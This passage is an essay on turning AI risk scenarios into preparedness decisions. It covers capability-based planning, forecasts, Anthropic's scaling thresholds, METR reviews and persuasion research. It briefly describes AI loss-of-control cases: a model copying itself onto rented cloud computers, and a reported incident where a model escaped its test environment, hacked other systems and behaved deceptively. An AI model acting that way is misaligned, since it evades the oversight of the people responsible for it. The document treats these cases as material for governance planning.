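Officials already have AI scenarios to draw on. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four, and *The future of AI*, written for European policymakers by the think tank CFG, has five, each with two endings. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that such work goes largely unused because nobody turns it into a list of what a government must be able to do.

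Mengesha and colleagues criticise the UK's two main tools, the National Risk Register and the AI 2030 scenarios. The register ranks threats by likelihood and impact. By their account, the assessment behind it excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or that assessors consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. It also treats AI as a long-running pressure, not as a possible cause of a sudden crisis. An unprecedented AI crisis can therefore drop off the list before anyone has prepared for it. The AI 2030 scenarios do cover such futures, but they don't set out what to do about them. This second criticism is a little harsh, since the Government Office for Science left out actions on purpose, and Mengesha and colleagues accept that exploring futures may be a necessary first step. They are right that somebody then has to decide what to do.

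Their own method starts from four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind, they choose three features that a scenario either has or lacks, then look for scenarios that cover all eight combinations. For loss of control, one feature is whether AI has been improving itself. They choose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood because a narrow set distorts the plans based on it. US emergency planners, for example, once decided what capabilities they needed using 15 scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism.

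They then list capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. For every pair of scenario and capability, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the capability meet a need in this scenario?
- Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
- Is it irreplaceable, so that the response fails without it?

The rater also scores its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.

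One of their examples is an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Suppose a rater gives the capability to cut off those computers invented scores of 3 for effectiveness and 2 for side effects, because innocent customers would lose service too. The rater also decides that a government could not do it in time without legal powers it does not yet have, and that nothing else would work. The official now knows to prepare those powers, which the story alone would not have shown.

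A government can rank the rated capabilities by whatever rule suits it. A "no-regret" rule favours those that help in many scenarios and do little harm, while another rule counts only those that decide the outcome. In a pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions ranked near the top under most rules, but it was decisive in only 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for the ability to contain deployed systems. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, so a government that had most of them might still fail.

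These numbers are only illustrations. The team did the rating itself, covering 13 of its 65 capabilities and rating each of those at most twice. It also gave every scenario equal weight, so whoever chooses the scenarios largely determines the results.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, would object that scenarios without estimates of likelihood cannot support trade-offs. A finance ministry choosing between AI preparations and flood defences does need some idea of likelihood, but officials can often decide without a full estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the powers and staff needed to cut off rented computers cost £20 million a year and would prevent £10 billion of damage in a crisis. The spending is worthwhile if the yearly chance of that crisis is above 1 in 500. Officials who disagree about the exact probability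 may still agree on whether it is above 1 in 500.

Mengesha and colleagues found that no body had the job of working out what AI crises would require. The UK already has a suitable place for this work in its National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 examined 23 of the government's abilities to respond to emergencies. Their August 2026 paper is a proposal, and they do not report that any government has adopted it.

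### Linking forecasts to choices

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view by studying forecasts. Their April review for RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, covers predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In one large survey, experts' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two rounds, to 2047. Framing the question differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Experts might not agree on a date before AGI arrives, so officials who wait for agreement could act too late.

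The review recommends preparing for forecast events as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without agreeing on how probable it is. Sarma and colleagues think decision makers have neglected forecasts partly because a forecast rarely shows what difference a decision would make. A minister who knows that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. Forecasters could estimate the chance with the policy and without it. In a hypothetical case where inspections of data centres would cut the chance of a disaster from 20 per cent to 12, the minister could consider whether a reduction of eight percentage points justifies the inspections.

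The RAND review also recommends that governments name in advance the events that would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks, or AI doing more than half of AI research. RAND began the review on its own initiative, so no government had promised to act on its findings.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

Several AI companies have made promises of this kind, describing a dangerous capability before any of their models has it and stating what they will do when one does. This could help with both kinds of reluctant decision maker. Sceptics can agree on what would count as the danger arriving without believing that it is near. Captured decision makers commit themselves while the sacrifice still seems distant, although they can try to escape the commitment later.

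Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. An earlier version allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after the required safeguards were in place. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, separating what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, objects that the company is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if a rival releases one first. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, replies in effect that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals made no similar commitments.

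Anthropic's stated reason is that if a careful company paused by itself, the least careful ones would set the pace. The argument is serious, but it also suits a company that earns money by not pausing, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much the argument and the money each mattered.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly due largely to automated research. At that rate, one year brings two years' progress. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is 9-fold, and a year at double speed would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

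On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated, in a filing for its sale of shares, that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports the company's explanation that it had judged by how fast its research was moving overall and by the models it expected to build next, not by the behaviour of its current ones. A document issued with its newest model a day earlier had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

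Among the scenario-like documents discussed here, this is the clearest case of a decision maker officially treating an expected future as grounds for action. But the action is modest. The plan beside the threshold commits Anthropic to:

- ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers
- central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for threats
- regular tests of how its Claude models behave, and of the safeguards on them
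- public risk reports, with review by an outside expert.

None of these measures is a pause, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that the policy makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by rivals. Anthropic recommends stronger standards for the industry but says it cannot promise to meet them alone. One is to make a convincing case that even state-backed thieves could not steal a model and cause catastrophic harm with it.

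### METR's reviews

The promise of outside review has produced better evidence than the government exercises. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research and overlooked acceleration short of full automation. METR expected the company to revise the report in response.

METR then reviewed the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the report. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and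 it said exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, yet the company's duties depended on it. A threshold agreed in advance settles what should happen once it is crossed, but people can still argue about whether it has been crossed. Adding the word "expect" to the rule helps by letting a company act before the measurements are conclusive, but it also leaves the timing to the company's judgement.

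The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the cuts.

Anthropic's threshold easily passes the dated-document test, because the company wrote the rule at least four months before applying it. The determination of 10 November is also a dated decision, but it concerns how to classify the company's progress. No public record yet connects it to a delayed model or a cancelled experiment at Anthropic, though less than a month has passed. METR provides partly independent evidence that the acceleration is real, but not that the threshold changed how Anthropic develops AI.

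Comparing Anthropic with other developers would not show whether the threshold made it do more, either. Mengesha and colleagues note that companies' thresholds differ widely and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a company has crossed one. Any AI company also has commercial reasons to protect its models from theft and to monitor its own systems. Anthropic's security budget and internal logs from before and after 10 November would show whether the threshold had an effect.

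## What the cases share, and how to present an AI risk scenario

Planners, consultants and campaigners have presented scenarios to oil company directors, cabinets, a liberation movement and AI companies. The table compares the main cases by audience, what the presenter stood to gain, and the decision attributed to the scenario.

| Case | Audience | Presenter's interest | Decision attached | Verdict |
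|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell's oil scenarios and its refineries, 1971–73 | Shell's directors and managers | Planners wanted influence inside the company | Slower building, but no named project | Cannot be known |
| Shell's 1971 scenarios and nuclear power | Shell's directors | The same | Purchase of half of General Atomic, 1973 | Changed a decision, with moderate confidence |
| Shell's oil warning to Britain, 1971–73 | Edward Heath's ministers | Shell feared regulation and nationalisation | A higher official oil price for 1985 | Changed attention and one assumption, but nothing that Britain built |
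| Shell's chemicals in 1975 and oil stocks in 1981 | Shell's managers | Planners wanted influence inside the company | A smaller expansion, and an early sale of surplus oil | Cannot be known |
| "The Greening of Russia", 1983 | Shell's managers | Planners, some of whom later sold scenarios | Staying out of the Troll gas field, which Shell did not do | Credit only |
| The $16 oil exercise, 1985 | Shell's top managers | Arie de Geus was promoting his ideas about learning | 150 engineers on a cheaper platform | Cannot be known |
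| Russia scenarios and Sakhalin II, 2002–06 | Shell's managers | Planners wanted influence inside the company | Sale of a majority share to Gazprom | Changed attention only |
| Climate scenarios, from 1989 | Shell's managers, later the public | The company sold the fuels that caused the harm | Sale of coal mines, 1999 | Changed attention; effect on coal cannot be known |
| The High Road, 1986 | P. W. Botha's cabinet and the South African public | Anglo American already wanted negotiations | Talks with the ANC | Changed attention only |
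| Mont Fleur, 1991–92 | ANC leaders and their rivals | Members of rival groups wrote it together | GEAR budget programme, 1996 | Changed the argument; effect on GEAR cannot be known |
| Beta Co | Nine senior managers | Consultants studying their own method | None | Changed no decision |
| Alpha-a, 2005 | Directors of an electronics firm | Consultants studying their own method | Size of a factory expansion | Stalled before anyone wrote a scenario |
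| CBC Co | Managers of a whisky bottler | Consultants studying their own method | Running the parent group's supply chain | Probably changed a decision |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | The public and US officials | Authors who feared loss of control | None | Changed attention only |
| Ottawa workshop, 2025 | Canadian security officials | Hosts who were already worried about AI | None | No effect on public policy; the rest is secret |
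| UK AI 2030 scenarios | Government departments | An office that wants departments to use its work | None named | Cannot be known |
| Anthropic's research threshold, 2026 | Anthropic's own leaders | A company that earns money by not pausing | Declaration of 10 November 2026 | Changed an official classification; effect on development unknown |

### What the few successes have in common

Scenarios seem to have changed decisions only at General Atomic and CBC, and the evidence in both cases is mainly insiders' recollections. Three other cases had smaller, documented effects. British ministers adopted a higher oil price, Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni took an argument for strict budgets into government, and Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold.

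In all five cases, the audience could take a definite step. Shell could buy a business, CBC could ask its parent company for control of the supply chain, and the ministers could choose one of three prices. By contrast, Beta's managers found no option they trusted, and *AI 2027* came out fifteen months before its authors' recommendations. The available step was also usually easy or attractive. Buying into nuclear power suited Shell, which liked to expand, and the ministers chose the middle price. Strict budgets were the exception because they were bound to disappoint many ANC voters, but the ANC heard the argument for them from its own economists.

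The five cases differ in most other ways. CBC's managers wrote their own scenarios, whereas the ministers read a report by civil servants. Shell's planners described several futures, while Anthropic's rule describes one. Not all the decisions were good, since Shell's reactor business failed.

Five cases that happen to have left records cannot prove that a method works. Another possible explanation is that decision makers use a scenario when it supports what they already want to do. A procedure drawn from these cases is a reasoned guess that nobody has tested as a whole.

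### Six steps

The board of an imaginary electricity company must decide by 30 June whether to let AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) operate the switches on its network. A planner thinks the agents could one day cause a long blackout, through an attack, a fault or behaviour that nobody stops in time.

1. Name the decision and its deadline. The planner should ask whether to sign the contract by 30 June, not whether AI is dangerous. The UK government published its AI scenarios without attaching a decision, and outsiders cannot tell what they changed. García Martínez (2026), in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes briefing British parliamentarians for ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. One of them interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now brings up possible next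 steps earlier in the conversation.

2. Find out what the audience already believes, and include it as the surprise-free scenario. Shell's planners copied theirs from the company's own plans. Private interviews also work, as long as the planner does not then confront the chief executive with his colleagues' dissent, as the consultants did at Alpha-a. Some beliefs come out only when someone asks. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recalls a parliamentarian who assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. At the electricity company, the operations director may assume that engineers can always take back control by hand.

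3. Show what would have to go right for that future to hold, as Shell's planners did with their "three miracles". The managers might list three conditions: the supplier's tests catch dangerous behaviour, attackers stay out, and engineers notice faults in time. If they give each an 80 per cent chance of holding for ten years, and the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. The managers should write the list themselves, because a planner can make any future look unlikely by adding conditions.

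4. Translate the risk into each listener's own responsibilities, as Shell's planners did in 1973. At the electricity company, the finance director needs the cost of a three-day blackout, and the head of operations needs to know how many engineers could still run the network by hand.

5. Agree signs and triggers beforehand. The board might decide that if the agents exceed their instructions three times in a month, engineers take over within a day. It should also choose who does the counting, since Anthropic and the evaluators at METR described nearly the same measurement differently. If AI develops quickly, yearly reviews will come too late, as Sarma and colleagues warn.

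6. Record what the board decided, and why. A page like that from 1973 would have shown whether Shell cancelled any refinery because of its scenarios. A board that rejects the warning should record that too, along with what would change its mind.

Two recent proposals add detail to these steps. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) describes a way to test written rules by giving an AI system more independence one level at a time. At the first level it helps a person, at the next it does a limited task that a person reviews, and at the last it has standing authority to act. The tester looks for the lowest level at which the rules fail. The electricity company's safety manual may require a duty engineer to approve every switch, which is impractical once agents make thousands of changes an hour. A sceptical board can accept that finding without agreeing on when dangerous AI will arrive.

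*From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a register of everything that must be true for a company's AI strategy to succeed. Each entry includes a grade for its evidence, such as "tested", "inferred" or "asserted", and an observation that would prove it false. After the review, the board records its decision, management's reply and the events that would reopen the question. Janssen has not tested the method in a real boardroom and recommends it only for large commitments, because it takes a lot of work.

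Triggers inside one organisation also have limits. AI companies have rules for what to do when their own models become dangerous, but according to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), they have none for crises that spread between fields, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biology laboratories. The electricity company would need to agree with its regulator and its AI supplier on who calls whom in such a crisis.

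### Sceptics

Some sceptics have never heard the argument. Among the AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. This is only a correlation, and people who already worry about AI probably read more about its dangers.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) came closer to measuring persuasion. Soares, who runs a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, spoke at Harvard in March 2026, and 89 people answered the same questions before and after the event. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the risk, nine raised their estimate of it and none lowered it. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

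Before the talk, 93 per cent of that audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and some may have felt pressure afterwards to agree with the speaker. The results still suggest that repeating the general case does little for people who already know it. They need new evidence on the particular assumption that keeps them unconvinced.

A real accident can supply that evidence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which Americans reacted to messages about AI risk. In July the researchers cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers instead described a newly reported incident involving the company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI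 model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. After hearing that story, people stopped dismissing catastrophic risk as scaremongering. The comparison is rough because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time and reports no scores.

British politicians seem to respond better to famous names than to the bare claim that AI could cause extinction. When García Martínez made that claim, they tended to ask how. When they saw a 2023 statement signed by Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies, some reacted with surprise or even discomfort, which gave García Martínez an opening to explain the concern behind it. Others suspected the company heads of hyping their products, and García Martínez answered by pointing to scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak out. Well-known names can get people to listen but do not test any assumption,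 whereas an incident does if it involves the kind of system the listener is about to buy.

Sceptics can sometimes support a measure without being convinced of the risk it addresses. People in the Engagious groups supported specific measures, such as compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives also preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Similarly, Shell's managers could pay for work on a cheaper platform in 1985 without believing that oil would fall to $16.

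### Popular, frightening and personal messages

A presenter may be tempted to switch to a more popular subject. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, did worst. The researchers work for campaigning organisations that want the public to demand action on AI. Their method ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked message may persuade some people, and they did not test the messages on officials.

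A board or minister who accepts a warning about jobs may approve a retraining scheme and still make no preparations for losing control of an AI system. The presenter has to connect the concern about jobs to the decision they want, or they will win support for a different one. They can honestly raise both dangers. According to the University of Zurich, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2025 that people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained concerned about its present harms.

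Frightening texts about AI may make readers doubt that safety testing works. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans extracts from articles about catastrophic AI risk. Afterwards the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe, but their views on losing control of AI did not clearly change. The result on testing is uncertain because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading. If it holds, a planner who wants money for safety tests should explain what tests can achieve as well as what could go wrong.

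Making a risk feel personal changes people's feelings more reliably than their policy views. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. In one experiment with 1,007 people, some used the system to write about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding, while others read an expert's story about science funding or wrote about something unrelated. A second experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

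In both experiments, the average person who wrote a personal story felt closer to the risk than about 64 per cent of those who read the expert's. The effect on policy views varied more. The average writer was more supportive than about 71 per cent of readers on satellite security, but only about 56 per cent on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. AI now gets a lot of coverage too, so writing a personal story about AI risk may change policy views as little as writing one about science funding did.

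Details helped some participants picture the danger but led others to reject the story. Many thought 14 months was too long to wait, and someone in the second experiment called their story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. A presenter who follows the fourth step should therefore use figures from the listener's own organisation and return to the decision at the end.

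### What if the warning is early?

Many sceptics accept that something could go wrong but doubt it will happen soon. Shell's planners wrote phantom scenarios for such people, and a planner today can do the same with a few lines of arithmetic.

Suppose the electricity company could train engineers and install equipment to run its network without AI. In this example, which uses invented figures, the preparation costs $20 million a year and takes two years to become effective, after which it cuts the cost of a serious AI incident from $300 million to $100 million. The table compares preparing now with never preparing.

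| When the incident comes | Spent on preparation | Saved | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | $20 million | Nothing | −$20 million |
| End of year 3 | $60 million | $200 million | +$140 million |
| End of year 5 | $100 million | $200 million | +$100 million |
| End of year 10 | $200 million | $200 million | Zero |
| Not within ten years | $200 million | Nothing | −$200 million |

The planner can now answer a director who asks "what if you are early?" without anyone having to agree on a date for the incident. Each year of being early costs $20 million. If the planner expects the incident in year 3 and it comes in year 5, the company is $40 million worse off than the planner promised but still $100 million ahead. Once the preparation works, it loses money only if the incident is more than ten years away.

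Preparing does not always pay. If no incident comes, the regret from having prepared is $200 million. The regret from not having prepared is $140 million if an incident comes in year 3 and $100 million if it comes in year 5. Suppose the directors think an incident will come either in year 5 or never. Preparing pays on average only if they think year 5 is more than two-thirds likely, because 100 × ⅔ equals 200 × ⅓. If they agree to stop preparing after five years without an incident, the most they can lose is $100 million, and the break-even probability falls to one-half.

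The board could also wait for a sign before spending. If a sign appears two years before the incident, the company spends $40 million, saves $200 million and comes out $160 million ahead, better than any row in the table. If it appears one year before, the company spends $20 million and saves nothing. With AI, however, the signs the board agreed on may not give it two years' notice. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, as *AI 2027* estimated for recent years, it grows 64-fold in two years. A company that waits until agents can work alone for an hour would have its engineers ready when agents can work alone for more than a working week.

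These sums ignore interest and assume that all the costs fall on the company. If it paid only a quarter of the cost of a blackout and its customers bore the rest, preparation would save the company $50 million. If the incident came at the end of year 3, the company would have spent $60 million and be $10 million worse off than if it had not prepared. The loss would be larger if the incident came later. The directors could believe everything the planner told them and still have a financial reason not to prepare.

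### Captured decision makers

Better evidence would not help with directors like these, and many people who shape AI policy may be in a similar position. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports a survey of American officials, former officials and experts. More than half put the risk of losing control of AI and causing a catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. In a second result, reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority also put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate to lead the world in AI.

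Disbelief is therefore not the only thing holding American policy back. These results do not prove that the respondents are captured. Some have left government, none can set policy alone, and some may think losing the race would be worse. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

Captured people need a way to act that is easier for them to accept, and sometimes a measure they want for other reasons will do. Heath's ministers would not strengthen the miners' union, but they stocked coal against a strike, and those stocks also helped when oil ran short. Similarly, the electricity company's directors might pay for manual control as protection against storms.

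Politicians can also use evidence that voters will not punish them for acting. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) found that 86 per cent of 1,007 likely US voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) found that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. That answers Vice President Vance's worry about a pause, at least in electoral politics. This evidence is weak, though. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for AI safety, and Trippenbach and colleagues report that people rank AI well below war, unemployment and climate change, so voters may agree with a rule and still not vote for the politician who passes it.

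Allies make it less risky to speak up. García Martínez found the first British signatories to ControlAI's statement the hardest to win, because they felt they were taking a risk. After 40 to 50 had signed, existing supporters began introducing their colleagues. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports 125 signatories by May 2026. About half of the politicians who were not already supporters when they met the campaigners went on to sign. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), written from outside the campaign, reports that politicians in London increasingly see AI as a security threat.

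Allies are scarcer in Washington. *What Washington Says About AGI* reviews public statements and counts roughly 20 members of Congress who take human-level AI seriously, though an AI model scored the statements. Others may worry in private. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes an April meeting where members of both parties told one another their fears. Politicians who learn in a small meeting that their opponents are also worried have less reason to expect an attack for saying so in public.

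So far the British campaign has gained attention but has not changed policy. In March 2026, a group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order AI systems or data centres to shut down in an emergency, but Parliament had not considered it when lgonza wrote. The people with power to act were hearing mostly from industry, whose voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one in meetings about AI at the responsible ministry. lgonza belongs to a group that works with ControlAI, so a more distant observer might judge the campaign less favourably, but the meeting figures come from official records.

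A rule that binds all competitors can make acting less costly for each of them. If every electricity company had to keep engineers who could run its network by hand, none would lose business by paying for them. Liability would instead make the company pay for its customers' share of the damage, so that preparation would again save it $200 million. AI companies have a similar problem. Sarma and colleagues note that a company may not want to measure how much of its research AI is doing, or share the figures, while its rivals keep theirs secret. They suggest that companies agree to measure it together. In the Engagious groups, some conservative men feared that American rules would not restrain China, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

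Some people will not change their minds however clearly a scenario is presented. The Shell coal manager who objected to seeing carbon dioxide so early in a report was probably one of them. A presenter can recognise such people by asking what evidence would change their minds and returning when it appears. Sceptics will usually reconsider, while captured listeners tend to find a new objection. If that happens, the presenter should leave a dated record of the warning and take it to the people who appoint, fund or regulate those listeners.

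### Manipulation, interest and speed

A vivid scenario can persuade people of something false. When researchers randomly assigned scenarios to transport experts, the experts' advice shifted towards the scenario they had read. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use their system to make an invented danger feel personal. They told participants the general scenario in advance and let them write much of the story, but someone else could use the system without telling people in advance.

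A presenter can test a technique by asking whether it would work equally well if the risk were imaginary. Keeping executives frustrated for days until they give in, as Pierre Wack reportedly planned to do before Shell's 1972 presentation, would work just as well. Asking managers to list what must go right would work less well, because they could find that their assumptions are sound. The presenter should also tell the audience from the start that they are looking at a scenario, say who paid for it, and describe at least one future in which the presenter is wrong.

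A scenario can be adapted to each listener, but the facts and probabilities should stay the same. The finance director and the head of operations, for example, can hear about different consequences. García Martínez advises against changing the message to please a political party, since listeners will notice the inconsistency and stop trusting the speaker. Giving everyone the full document is a simple safeguard.

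Presenters may also be mistaken or have something to gain. Shell was right about oil and stood to gain from saying so. Its planners also reasoned well about oil exporters, yet that reasoning led the company into a failed reactor business. AI companies gain from seeming powerful, and alarm brings campaign groups donations. Janssen suggests that reviewers should not report to the person whose plan they are reviewing or profit if it goes ahead. Managers may correct factual errors but not rewrite the findings, and if they withhold a document, the reviewers report that too. The same rules should apply to a planner who would run the safety programme they recommend. Boards can limit the damage from an honest mistake by choosing steps they can reverse, such as a one-year contract with the AI supplier.

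Scenario planning may also be too slow for AI. Mont Fleur took about a year, and a company may replace its AI agents several times in that period. AI can speed up the writing. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes a way to produce a consistent set of energy scenarios in days instead of months, with AI models playing the experts. But simulated experts may share the blind spots of the model that plays them, and using them in place of people loses the effect of taking part. Mont Fleur changed its participants more than anyone else, and one of them later became finance minister.

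A planner can therefore use AI to draft the scenarios and save the managers' time for challenging the assumptions and agreeing the triggers. The electricity company's board could read the drafts in May, spend a day on its assumptions and triggers, and still decide by 30 June. Some preparation can start before that work is done. In a first assessment, Mengesha and colleagues found that every AI crisis in their collection could happen in at least two of the UK's five scenarios for 2030, so a government can prepare for one of those crises without first deciding which scenario it is in.
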